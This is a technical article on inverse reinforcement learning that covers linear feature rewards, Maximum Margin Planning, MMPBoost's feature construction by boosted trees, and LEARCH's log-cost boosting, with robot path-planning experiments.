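# Boosted cost functions and automatically built reward features in inverse reinforcement learning

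## Rewards as weighted sums of chosen features, and where they fail

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which scores how good each situation or action is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, it is easier to record good behaviour than to write down a reward for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither trusted himself to set the weights, meaning how much each of these matters. They could, however, easily record two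 minutes of driving.

Most early methods assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties, such as speed or slope, that a designer lists in advance. The algorithm learns only the weights. From the mid-2000s, several research groups tried to avoid relying on a fixed list. Some used boosting, which sums many small classifiers or regression models to form one nonlinear cost function. Others had the algorithm build new features by logically combining the designer's.

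### The problem in formal terms

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state after taking an action, and a reward for each state or state-action pair. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most versions add a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action, and its value is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

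A planner is a program that finds the best policy for a given reward. On a map where every move succeeds, a policy for getting from a start to a goal amounts to a path, and fast search algorithms such as A* can find the best one. In this setting, roboticists usually work with costs, which are negative rewards, and the planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost.

A demonstration is a recorded path, or a set of state-action pairs, from an expert whose behaviour someone wants to imitate. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given the decision process without its reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes and found that many rewards explain the same behaviour, a difficulty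 that persists. A reward of zero everywhere explains all behaviour, because under it every policy is equally good. Any usable method therefore needs something beyond the demonstrations to choose among the candidate rewards.

### The linear reward

The linear assumption gives every state-action pair a list of k feature values, f(s,a), and sets

c(s,a) = w·f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + … + wₖfₖ(s,a).

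On a map, the features might be elevation, slope and the presence of vegetation, and w holds one weight for each. The algorithm learns these k weights instead of a separate cost for every cell. Unlike a table of per-cell costs, the weights also apply to any new map with the same measurements.

This form was attractive because the cost of a whole path, which is the sum of its step costs, equals w times the path's feature totals. The cost of a thousand-step drive therefore depends on only k feature totals. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this property. They define a policy's feature totals as the average discounted sum of each feature along its paths, and show that the policy's value is w times those totals. If a learner's totals lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for any true weights whose absolute values sum to no more than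 1, so the learner does not need to find the true weights. The number of demonstrations sufficient for this guarantee grows roughly as k log k and does not depend on the number of states.

Their driving simulator had 15 features. Five recorded the car's position (three lanes and two off-road strips) and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the lane. From one two-minute demonstration each, the algorithm reproduced five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The designer had built in a nonlinear treatment of distance before learning began by splitting it into ten features, one per car length from −7 to +2. The weights could therefore give the reward any shape over distance, whereas a single feature for distance in metres would have allowed only a straight line.

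Abbeel and Ng noted that every reward is linear in the features if there is one feature per state-action pair, though those weights would carry nothing over to an unfamiliar map. If the true reward contains a part that the features cannot express, the learned policy falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to that part's largest value. They ended by listing nonlinear rewards, automatic feature construction and feature selection as open problems.

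### Maximum Margin Planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning* (MMP), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) adapted the linear cost to robots that plan routes across many different maps. Each training example is a map with feature values in every cell and a demonstrated path between its own start and goal. MMP is designed to find a cost function under which the planner's paths look like the expert's, on these maps and on new ones. It does not assume that the expert is optimising a hidden reward.

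For that, the demonstrated path has to be the cheapest. MMP demands more: the demonstration must win by a margin, and the margin must be larger against worse alternatives. "Worse" needs a definition, and the loss field supplies it. A loss field gives every state-action pair a number for how bad it is to be there when the demonstration is elsewhere. In its simplest form it is 0 along the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere else. Write F(path) for the feature totals of a path and L(path) for the sum of the loss field along it. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, a later paper that restates MMP in terms of costs, give the constraint as

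w·F(demonstration) ≤ w·F(path) − L(path), for every path on the map.

Under the simple loss field, a path that strays from the demonstration for two cells must cost at least 2 more than the demonstration, and one that strays for fifty cells must cost at least 50 more.

A map has too many paths to check individually, but if the constraint holds for the path that makes the right-hand side smallest, it holds for all of them. The right-hand side sums each step's cost minus its loss, so the ordinary planner can find that path by running on a cost map with the loss field subtracted. This is called loss-augmented planning. During training, the subtraction lowers the cost of the wrong places, and the demonstration must still come out ahead of the other paths. The robot plans without the loss field after training.

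Usually no weights satisfy every constraint on every map, so MMP minimises the total violation:

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ w·Fᵢ(demonstrationᵢ) − min over paths { w·Fᵢ(path) − Lᵢ(path) } ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The bracket is the amount by which the demonstration on map i loses to the best handicapped rival. It is never negative, because the demonstration is one of the available paths and has zero loss. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number would turn even a tiny advantage into a margin of any size, so the margin would be meaningless. The margin also deals with the all-zero cost function that troubled Ng and Russell, because at w = 0 the bracket equals the largest loss of any path on the map, which is about as bad a score as a demonstration can get. The objective is convex, so simple downhill steps of suitably shrinking size lead to its global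 minimum.

Each round, the algorithm runs the loss-augmented planner on every map and then adjusts the weights:

w ← w − α [ (1/N) Σᵢ ( Fᵢ(demonstrationᵢ) − Fᵢ(planned pathᵢ) ) + λw ],

where α is the step size. Suppose there is one map with two features, "road" and "grass". The demonstration crosses nine road cells and one grass cell. The planned path cuts a corner and crosses three road cells and four of grass. The difference in totals is +6 for road and −3 for grass. With α = 0.1, and leaving out the small λ term, the weight on road falls by 0.6 and the weight on grass rises by 0.3. Road gets cheaper, grass gets dearer, and the planner tries again. A* also needs positive costs, so after each step the algorithm moves the weights back to the nearest values that respect this limit.

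Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on overhead images, training it on a single path that kept to the road in one experiment and a single path that used trees as cover in another. Both times, the planner reproduced the behaviour on a part of the map not used in training. With laser readings from a helicopter, the learned paths mostly matched the demonstrations on held-out ground, and where they differed they still avoided buildings and grass. Two alternative methods did worse. A classifier trained to predict the next move was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but stringing its predictions together produced poor paths. A regression model trained on areas that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost produced maps that looked right but led to clearly inferior plans. Much of this evidence consists of pictures, supported by one curve of held-out loss, but it makes a fair case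 for learning through the planner.

The features in the road-and-trees test, though, were five colour classes that the researchers had extracted from the satellite image, plus smoothed copies of them. As with Abbeel and Ng's ten distance slots, the researchers had done part of the hard work before the algorithm started.

### A driver who slows down for the police

For example, a driver might go fast when no police are near and slow otherwise. A designer might reasonably supply two base features, "fast" and "police", each 1 or 0. The linear reward is then w₀ + w₁·fast + w₂·police.

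| Situation | Linear reward | With "fast and police" added |
|---|---|---|
| No police, slow | w₀ | w₀ |
| No police, fast | w₀ + w₁ | w₀ + w₁ |
| Police, slow | w₀ + w₂ | w₀ + w₂ |
| Police, fast | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ | w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ |

Under the linear reward, going fast instead of slow gains w₁ on the empty road. It also gains w₁ beside a police car, because w₂ appears in both rows and cancels. The driver's behaviour requires w₁ to be positive in one case and negative in the other, so no weights produce it, however many demonstrations there are.

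We can add a conjunction, a feature that is on only when "fast" and "police" both hold, with weight w₃. The gain from going fast is still w₁ on the empty road but becomes w₁ + w₃ near the police. With w₁ = 1 and w₃ = −3, the gains are +1 and −2, so the reward matches the driver's behavior.

The same failure appears in feature totals. On a road with ten stretches, five of them with police, a careful driver goes fast on the five empty stretches and slow on the others, which gives totals of 5 for "fast" and 5 for "police". A perverse driver who goes slow on the empty stretches and fast past the police has the same totals, so a method that uses only these totals cannot tell the two drivers apart. If MMP's planner returned the perverse drive, the difference in totals would be zero and the demonstration would contribute nothing to the weight update. The conjunction "fast and police" separates the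 drivers, with a total of 0 for the careful one and 5 for the perverse one.

The example assumes that speed has no effect on how long the police stay nearby. On a real highway it does, so a positive weight on "police" would reward the car for staying beside patrol cars. The car would then slow down near them, as in the demonstration, but for the opposite reason. On a road with different traffic, the same reward would make the car seek out police. A linear reward can thus produce the right behavior on the roads it was fitted to and the wrong behavior elsewhere, which is a reason to test learned rewards in environments not used in training.

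*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, describes a simulated highway driving task. The driver goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, earlier methods, including linear ones, did only modestly worse than the paper's nonlinear method on the training highways but much worse on new ones. This is roughly what one would expect from rewards that fit the behaviour through the wrong features.

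*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) reports an earlier comparison, in which the demonstrated "outlaw" policy speeds except near police. That policy averaged a speed of 2.375. The policies learned by linear MMP and by Abbeel and Ng's method averaged 1.056 and 1.055, close to the 1.053 of a random policy. In the videos, the MMP car drives a short distance and then drops to the lowest speed. The missing conjunction may not explain all of this, because the simulator also supplied many distractor features irrelevant to the task, and a boosted version of MMP that does construct new features also averaged 1.056.

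A weighted sum also cannot give the lowest cost to a middle value of a feature, because a cost that is linear in one measurement can only rise or fall with it. If a road in an aerial photograph is mid-grey, between dark trees and bright roofs, no weight on brightness gives the road the lowest cost. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, tested linear MMP on almost exactly this problem, using a greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant as features. The best cost map it found was high nearly everywhere, and the planner drew something close to a straight line from start to goal. The same group had developed MMP, and they described linearity in prespecified features as "arguably the most restrictive assumption" in their framework.

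### Supplying, combining and discarding features

It helps to separate three jobs that the phrase "choosing the features" runs together.

Supplying base features means deciding what to measure. If nothing in the data records where the police are, for example, no combination of the other features can reliably recover that information. The usual complaint about linear rewards is based on this limitation. In *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) object that the designer must specify every relevant feature in advance, which they consider impossible for real-world tasks.

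Combining means turning the measurements into features whose weighted sum is the right reward. The designer of the police task could do this by hand by adding "fast and police" to the list, and a linear method would then work. In their paper on Gaussian processes, Levine and colleagues say they would expect linear methods to do about as well as their own where good features for a linear reward are already known, but they doubt that anyone can count on this in practice. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the premise that such features are hard to specify by hand. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to consider, before allowing for negated conditions.

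A linear method can in principle discard irrelevant features by giving them zero weight. But a handful of demonstrations contains coincidences, such as the expert happening to be in the left lane whenever a motorcycle was behind, and every extra feature is another chance to fit one. Abbeel and Ng measured the effect of irrelevant features on a grid world divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region and rewards in only a few. Their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which regions had non-zero rewards, without saying how large the rewards were. Combining features also makes discarding harder, because an algorithm that constructs new features has more of them to sort through. In the outlaw result, the ability to construct features did not help a learner swamped by distractors, which suggests that a method can get better at combining features without getting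 better at discarding them.

Because MMP penalises large weights, a feature whose values are ten times larger than another's tends to dominate the cost, since even a small weight on it has a large effect. Ratliff and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the original method. Choosing to measure a distance in metres rather than kilometres can therefore change the learned cost, even if nobody intended it to.

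Weighted sums are still in use. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists methods that model the reward as an inner product of features and weights alongside methods that use neural networks. Designers also contribute more than a feature list. The table lists everything the designer supplied for MMP as Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich ran it in 2006.

| Choice | What linear MMP used |
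|---|---|
| Base features | Colour classes or laser statistics for each map cell, plus smoothed copies |
| Combining | A weighted sum; anything else by hand, beforehand |
| Discarding | No selection step; a penalty on large weights |
| Loss field | A count of visited states that the demonstration avoids, smoothed so that near misses count for less |
| Weak learner | None |
| Planner and dynamics | A* on a grid, with moves to the eight neighbouring cells |
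| Stopping rule | A set number of rounds, with step sizes fixed in advance |

Designing the loss field takes more judgement than its simple form suggests. The paper reports somewhat better results from the smoothed version, which tolerates a path one cell to the side of the demonstration, but the designer has to decide how far that tolerance extends. The paper also notes that a designer can use the loss field to mark particular places as bad, which amounts to writing part of the cost function by hand.

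The learned reward also depends on the planner and the dynamics (the model of what each action does), because the algorithm compares the demonstration only with what the planner can produce under that model. Arora and Doshi count both the dynamics and the features as prior knowledge on which accuracy depends. If the expert's steering is noisy and the model leaves the noise out, the algorithm has to fit the effects of the noise through the reward.

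The choice of when to stop can be subjective. For the driving styles, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and then picked a policy by inspection. The stopping rule matters less in MMP, since the objective has a single minimum value and λ limits the weights. It matters more when each round can add a new piece to the cost function, because the number of rounds then determines how complicated the function becomes.

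Those new pieces come from the weak learner, which linear MMP does not have. A weak learner is a simple classifier or regression model, often a small decision tree, that takes suggestions for raising or lowering the cost at particular feature values and extends them to nearby values. Boosting uses it in place of the fixed weighted sum, so the designer chooses the kind of tree and how large it can grow instead of guessing the right combinations of features.

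## MMPBoost: adding features by training classifiers

MMPBoost keeps the weighted sum of Maximum Margin Planning (MMP) but lets the list of features grow. When the planner still chooses the wrong path with the best available weights, the algorithm trains a small classifier to tell that path from the demonstrated one and adds the classifier's output as a new feature. Ratliff and colleagues published the method in 2006, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. Kernels, a standard technique that uses similarities between examples instead of explicit features, could also make MMP nonlinear, but Ratliff and colleagues note that this can take a great deal of memory and computation.

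### Boosting as gradient descent over functions

Boosting began as a way of building a good classifier out of poor ones. AdaBoost, the best-known version, trains a simple classifier, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another on the reweighted examples, and repeats. The final prediction is a weighted vote of these classifiers. Mason, Bartlett and colleagues showed in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* that AdaBoost and nearly all the other voting methods of the time could be understood as gradient descent on an error measure, adding one function at each step.

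Ordinary gradient descent adjusts a list of numbers. It works out how the error would change if each number rose slightly, then moves all of them a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Mason and colleagues did the same with a whole function F, such as the combined vote. If C(F) is the error of F on the training data, adding a small multiple ε of another function h changes the error to approximately

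C(F + εh) ≈ C(F) + ε⟨∇C(F), h⟩.

The functional gradient ∇C(F) gives, at each training input, the rate at which the error changes as F increases at that input alone. The angle brackets denote the average, over the training inputs, of the product of the two functions' values. To reduce the error, h should have the opposite sign to the gradient at each input. The ideal choice is −∇C(F), but a weak learner can only produce functions of some simple kind, so it looks for the one with the largest value of −⟨∇C(F), h⟩.

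Mason and colleagues show that, for classifiers that output +1 or −1, this is the same as minimizing the weighted error, which AdaBoost's weak learner was already doing. AdaBoost is the special case in which each example contributes an error of e^(−yF(x)), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1. A different error formula gives a different boosting algorithm. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) developed the approach for regression and classification, with special treatment of the case where each added function is a decision tree.

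Boosting is useful for planning because its error measure need not compare predictions with labels one at a time. Nobody can label a patch of ground with its correct cost, but MMP measures how badly a cost function explains a set of demonstrated paths.

### Pushes from the two paths

To get the functional gradient of MMP's objective, replace the weighted sum w·f with any function c(f) of the base features. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the objective is

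R[c] = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σ over demonstrationᵢ c(f) − min over paths Σ over path { c(f) − l } ].

The inner sums run over the steps of a path. At each step, f denotes the base feature values and l denotes the value of the loss field.

Suppose the loss-augmented planner has found the minimising path on each map. If a change in c is too small to make the planner switch to another path, the bracket is the cost of the demonstrated steps minus the cost of the planned steps, plus a fixed amount of loss. Now raise c slightly at a single feature value x. The bracket goes up once for every demonstrated step that has the value x, and down once for every planned step that has it. The gradient is therefore a collection of spikes:

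∇R[c] = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σ over demonstrationᵢ δ(f) − Σ over planned pathᵢ δ(f) ],

where δ(f) is a spike located at f and zero everywhere else. Descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the cost down at feature values found along the demonstration and up at those found along the planned path. Where both paths cross similar ground equally often, the pushes cancel. Linear MMP responds to the same pushes, but it can only do so by changing its k weights.

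Using the spikes themselves as the change to the cost function would leave it unchanged almost everywhere on a new map. With several finely graded measurements per cell, hardly any cell there will have exactly the values of a cell that one of the paths visited. Grubb and Bagnell (2011), in *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, give this as one reason for projection, which replaces the gradient with the closest match among the functions that the weak learner can produce. Their other reason is that the gradient is awkward to compute with directly.

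### From pushes to a trained classifier

Projection turns out to be an ordinary machine learning problem. Give each visited step j a label yⱼ, which is +1 if the step lies on the planned path and −1 if it lies on the demonstration, and a weight αⱼ for the strength of the push. If the weak learner's functions output only +1 or −1, the best match is the h that maximises

Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ h(xⱼ).

Each step adds αⱼ to this total if h predicts its label correctly and subtracts αⱼ otherwise. Maximising the total therefore means minimising the weighted number of mistakes, which standard classification software can do at least approximately.

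Regression trees can output any number, which causes a difficulty, because doubling h would double the total without improving the fit. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues follow Friedman and minimise a weighted squared error instead:

Σⱼ αⱼ (yⱼ − h(xⱼ))².

Expanding the square gives the same matching term as before, plus a penalty on the size of h. If h can only be +1 or −1, the penalty is constant, so the two criteria pick the same function.

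In a regression tree with equal weights, the best prediction for each leaf is the average of its labels. For example, in a photograph where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose trees are at 0.2, the road is at 0.5 and roofs are at 0.9. The demonstration crosses ten cells of road and two of trees. The planned path crosses two cells of road, four of trees and two of roof. A regression tree with three leaves gives the following.

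| Leaf | Planned steps (+1) | Demonstrated steps (−1) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, below 0.35 | 4 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Mid-grey | 2 | 10 | −0.67 |
| Bright, above 0.7 | 2 | 0 | +1.00 |

Adding this function to the cost with a positive weight lowers the cost of mid-grey ground and raises the cost of everything darker or brighter. Linear MMP would instead compare the total brightness of the two paths, which is 5.4 for the demonstration and 3.6 for the planned path. It would then lower the cost of brightness, which favours the roofs most.

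Trees can also combine features. A cell reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the path there, so with yes-or-no features each leaf is a conjunction. For the driver who slows down near police, a tree that tests "police" and then "fast" has a separate leaf for driving fast past a patrol car.

The tree-growing program may not find that tree. Most such programs choose one test at a time, based on how much it immediately improves the fit. Suppose the planned drive is the one from the earlier example that is slow on the five empty stretches and fast past the five patrol cars. Whichever feature the program tests first, each side of the split contains five +1 labels and five −1 labels, so the test doesn't improve the fit. A program that requires an immediate gain would stop there, although two tests in a row would separate the drives perfectly. An exact tie is unlikely in real data, but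 it shows that a weak learner able to represent a combination of features may still fail to find it.

### The MMPBoost loop

Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features with linear MMP, and subtract the loss field from the resulting cost maps.
2. Run the planner on these maps to get one loss-augmented path per training example.
3. Collect the base feature values along the planned paths and label them +1. Do the same along the demonstrations and label those −1.
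4. Train a classifier or regression tree on the labelled values.
5. Apply it to every cell of every training map, add its output to the list of features, and return to step 1.

After T rounds, the cost function is

c(f) = w·f + v₁h₁(f) + v₂h₂(f) + … + v_T h_T(f),

where h₁ to h_T are the constructed features and v₁ to v_T their weights. The same trees and weights then produce a cost map for any new place with the same base features.

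Step 1 refits all the weights each time, old and new, whereas plain functional gradient descent would set only the weight of the newest function. Refitting lets the algorithm reduce the weight of an early tree once later ones serve the same purpose better. It also makes reversing the labels harmless, as the 2006 paper does in one passage, because the refit can assign a negative weight to compensate.

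MMPBoost refits the weights mainly because A* needs positive costs. Linear MMP keeps costs positive by correcting the weights, but Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Learning to Search* that this correction is harder to apply to a function that can change freely. They therefore put the whole linear algorithm inside the boosting loop, so MMPBoost must run a linear fit, with repeated planning on every map, for each feature it adds. They later judged that this made MMPBoost harder to implement and slow to converge. Their next method, LEARCH, instead keeps costs positive by boosting the logarithm of the cost.

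MMPBoost never removes a feature from the list. A tree can ignore irrelevant measurements, but they all remain in the linear part of the cost. Levine and colleagues point out that the method has no step for selecting the relevant ones.

### Convergence

Mason and colleagues proved that boosting approaches the lowest error that any combination of the weak learner's functions can reach, provided that the error measure is convex, its gradient changes gradually, and the weak learner finds the best match in every round. MMP's objective is convex, but its gradient does not change gradually, because a tiny change in the costs can make the planner switch to a completely different path, which changes all the pushes at once.

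Grubb and Bagnell give a small example of how this can go wrong. It has two inputs and the error 2|F(x₁)| + |F(x₂)|, which is smallest when F is zero at both. The weak learner can return a function that equals +1 or −1 at one input and 0 at the other. As long as F is not zero at x₁, the gradient has size 2 there and at most 1 at x₂, so the function that best matches the gradient always changes F at x₁. The algorithm steps back and forth across zero at x₁ and never corrects x₂, however large the error there is. With a squared error, the gradient at x₁ would shrink as F(x₁) approached zero, and the gradient at x₂ would soon be larger.

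Something similar could happen in planning if every new tree addressed the same large disagreement with the demonstrations and left smaller ones uncorrected. MMPBoost's refit should help because it can adjust existing features without training another tree. But Grubb and Bagnell, writing five years after MMPBoost, knew of no convergence result for boosting in this setting.

Grubb and Bagnell proposed two remedies. The first trains several weak learners per round, each on the part of the gradient that the previous ones failed to match, and uses more of them in later rounds. The second trains one weak learner per round and carries the unmatched part over to the next round. Both are guaranteed to converge for convex objectives, but the guarantees cover only training error. Grubb and Bagnell compared both methods with plain projection on a maximum margin planning problem, using small neural networks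 as weak learners. However, the clear failures of plain projection came on two of their four multiclass classification datasets, where it kept cycling through the same weak learners.

### Roads in a greyscale photograph

The first test of MMPBoost used paths that people drew on publicly available overhead images. This was the greyscale task on which linear MMP planned almost straight lines, with the same seven base features (the image, five blurred copies and a constant). The blurs were Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so each pixel became an average of its surroundings weighted towards nearer pixels. The weak learner was a regression tree with ten leaves.

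On a held-out image of similar terrain, MMPBoost matched the human path well. The first feature it constructed mostly detected roads, although nobody had labelled any. Ratliff and colleagues were surprised that MMPBoost also outperformed linear MMP when they gave the linear method extra features hand-engineered for this imagery. Unfortunately, they give no figures for that comparison, which is the most direct evidence that constructed features can replace a designer's.

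A later experiment in *Learning to Search* complicates the explanation. Ratliff and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very similar feature set, made up only of blurred greyscale images, but this time they compared linear MMP with the exponential of a weighted sum, which uses no trees. Within six rounds, the exponential version reproduced the expert's behaviour on a held-out region. Exponentiating a weighted sum keeps the cells in the same order of cost but stretches the differences, so bad ground can cost many times as much as good ground. A weighted sum of blurs can also pick out something like a road by subtracting a wide blur from a narrow one, which measures how a spot differs from its surroundings. The narrow range of linear MMP's costs therefore probably explains much of its poor result on photographs. MMPBoost's trees may have helped partly by widening that range, as well as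 by combining features in new ways.

### Driving off-road

The second test used a large mobile robot that had to avoid obstacles missing from overhead images. An experienced operator drove it by remote control through several kilometres of difficult terrain. Laser scanners and cameras on the robot supplied the base features for each cell of a local map, including the estimated height and slope of the ground and the colour and density of laser returns at various heights.

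Here the demonstrations were harder to interpret. The operator usually stood behind or beside the robot and could see things that its sensors could not. The recordings also showed where the robot went, which did not exactly match where the operator intended to go at a given moment. Ratliff and colleagues assumed that the next 10 metres driven were the intended path. To reflect what the operator knew about the ground further ahead, they used their global planner to estimate the cost of reaching the goal from each point on the edge of the 10-metre map. The operator tried to help by reacting to unexpected obstacles when they were about 10 metres away.

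This gave 301 examples. With eight-leaf classification trees, MMPBoost reached a significantly lower average loss within a few rounds than the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. In one example, the engineered system planned a shortcut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on a narrow path between the trees, as the operator had.

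The comparison favours the learned system in two ways. The loss measures agreement with this operator's driving, which MMPBoost was trained to imitate, while the engineers were not specifically trying to match it. The averages also appear to cover the same examples that MMPBoost learned from, with no held-out result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that boosting can correct mistakes in a hand-tuned cost function, but weaker evidence that the corrected robot would drive better somewhere new.

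### Planning footsteps faster

In the third test, the expert was a footstep planner, a program that chooses where a legged robot puts each foot. It finds good routes over rough ground but is too slow for frequent replanning. Ratliff and colleagues used MMPBoost to train a much simpler planner, which moves the robot's body across a flat cost map, to imitate the footstep planner's body paths. They then used the simple planner to guide the footstep planner's search.

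The guidance works through A*'s heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* explores the partial paths with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds an optimal path, but an estimate that is far too low makes it explore many dead ends. Straight-line distance has this problem on rough terrain. The researchers already had a better heuristic, a similar simple planner with a hand-engineered cost map.

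They generated random terrain and trained ten-leaf regression trees to turn height maps into cost maps for two robots, the two-legged HRP-2 and the four-legged LittleDog. The table gives means and, in brackets, standard deviations. "Speed-up" is the number of search nodes explored with the older heuristic divided by the number explored with the learned one. "Extra cost" roughly corresponds to extra footsteps, so a negative number favours the learned heuristic. Inflation multiplies the heuristic by about 2.5, which is the usual practice, and best-first search ignores the cost so far.

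| Robot and search | Older heuristic | Speed-up | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, no inflation | Straight line | 123.39 (270.97) | 0.91 (10.08) |
| Biped, no inflation | Engineered | 20.31 (33.11) | −0.69 (6.7) |
| Biped, inflated | Straight line | 10.55 (17.51) | 9.82 (11.78) |
| Biped, inflated | Engineered | 11.26 (32.07) | 2.55 (6.82) |
| Biped, best-first | Straight line | 272.99 (1601.62) | −609.66 (5315.03) |
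| Biped, best-first | Engineered | 6.4 (17.85) | 3.42 (37.97) |
| Quadruped, inflated | Straight line | 2.19 (2.24) | 3.69 (7.39) |
| Quadruped, inflated | Engineered | 3.51 (4.11) | −4.34 (8.93) |

The standard deviation of the speed-up is larger than the mean in every row. Since a ratio can't be negative, a spread that wide usually means that a few maps with very large speed-ups raise the average, and a typical map gains less. The gains were consistent in at least one setting, though. For the biped, search was faster with the learned heuristic without inflation than with either of the others on all 90 held-out maps.

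With the usual inflation, the biped's search explored about a tenth as many nodes, by the average ratio, but its plans had roughly ten more footsteps than with straight-line distance and two or three more than with the engineered heuristic. The quadruped gained less in this setting, which Ratliff and colleagues attribute to orientation mattering more for a four-legged robot. Node counts leave out the time spent computing the heuristic, which is negligible for straight-line distance but not for a second planner.

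Of the three tests, the comparison with the engineered heuristic best shows what learning can replace. Both heuristics come from a simple planner on a flat cost map. The engineered heuristic's map required manual tuning, while the learned heuristic's map came from examples that the footstep planner could generate in any quantity without a human demonstrator.

### Cost maps without feature engineering

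Ratliff and colleagues suggest that MMPBoost could in principle turn any overhead image into a cost map "with no human intervention and feature engineering". That would spare roboticists feature selection, which Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues describe in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a web page about the project, as one of roboticists' most frequent complaints about machine learning.

The road detector supports the suggestion up to a point. The algorithm learned which shades of grey, at which levels of blur, indicate a road without being told. But each tree works on one cell at a time and uses only that cell's seven base features. With the greyscale value alone, a patch of road and a patch of roof of the same shade would receive the same cost, however many trees the algorithm added. The blurred copies supply information about the surroundings, and the researchers chose to include them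 and chose their widths. The blurs also treat all directions alike, so the seven features contain no information about which way a road runs. Choosing five blur widths is still feature engineering, though it is far less work than designing a road detector, and the same five might serve for many images.

The driving test offers less support because MMPBoost started with the engineers' feature maps and added to them. Software had already converted the laser readings into estimates of slope and height before MMPBoost trained its first tree.

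The held-out photograph showed terrain similar to the training region, so the test doesn't establish that the method works on "any overhead image". A tree that splits on brightness depends on the road having roughly the same shade in both places. Under different light, the road could end up in a leaf to which the algorithm had assigned a high cost. Someone would then have to draw new example paths or adjust the images to a common brightness.

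## LEARCH: boosting the logarithm of the cost function

LEARCH, short for "learning to search", uses the same objective as MMPBoost but boosts the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself. Ratliff and colleagues had already used it on robots when they published its derivation in 2009. For each set of base feature values f, LEARCH learns a log-cost s(f), which can be any number, positive or negative. The planner works with

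c(f) = exp(s(f)),

which is always above zero. LEARCH can therefore do without the linear fit that MMPBoost repeats for every new feature, and it plans only once per map in each round.

### Why planners need positive costs

Negative costs can leave a planner without a lowest-cost path. If two neighbouring cells cost −0.1 each, stepping from one to the other and back lowers the total by 0.2, so the planner can always improve a path by repeating this loop. A* also needs an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true value. If every cell costs at least 0.2 and the goal is at least 50 moves away, 10 is a safe estimate. Without a positive minimum cost per cell, the planner can't derive such an estimate from the distance to the goal.

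Ordinary boosting adds each new function to the cost, so the total can fall below zero. Suppose a cell starts at a cost of 1, the step size is 0.3, and the weak learner outputs −1 there in every round. After four rounds the cost is −0.2. LEARCH instead adds the same outputs to the log-cost s, which multiplies the cost by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, each round. After four rounds the cost is 0.30, and further rounds bring it closer to zero without reaching it.

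This kind of update comes from exponentiated gradient descent, which Kivinen and Warmuth studied in the 1990s as a way to learn a list of positive weights. Each step of ordinary gradient descent is a compromise between lowering the error and staying close to the current weights, with squared distance as the measure of closeness. Exponentiated gradient descent measures closeness by

Σⱼ [ wⱼ log(wⱼ/vⱼ) − wⱼ + vⱼ ],

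where v holds the current weights and w the new ones. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 adds 0.39 to this sum, but raising one from 10 to 11 adds only 0.05. Squared distance treats the two changes alike. The best compromise under the new measure multiplies each weight by exp(−α × its gradient), where α is the step size. A few important weights grow quickly while the rest shrink towards zero, which makes the method robust when most features are irrelevant.

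LEARCH shares only part of that advantage. The cost at each set of feature values plays the role of a weight, so LEARCH favours cost functions that assign very high costs to a few kinds of terrain and low costs to many. Ratliff and colleagues consider this natural in robotics, where costs often span a large range. But such a cost function can still depend on a distractor feature, because a tree may split on one and exponentiating the tree's output does not undo the split.

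### The algorithm step by step

LEARCH takes a set of maps with base features, a demonstration on each map, and a loss field for each demonstration. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Set s to 0 everywhere, so that every cell costs 1.
2. Start the round with an empty training set.
3. On each map, compute exp(s) for every cell, subtract the loss field, and run the planner on the result.
4. For each cell on the planned path, add its feature values to the training set with the label +1. Do the same for the demonstration with the label −1. The weight of each entry is the number of times the path visits the cell.
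5. Train a regression model or classifier h on these weighted labels.
6. Replace s with s + αh. The step size α may shrink from round to round.
7. Return to step 2. After T rounds, stop and output exp(s) as the cost function.

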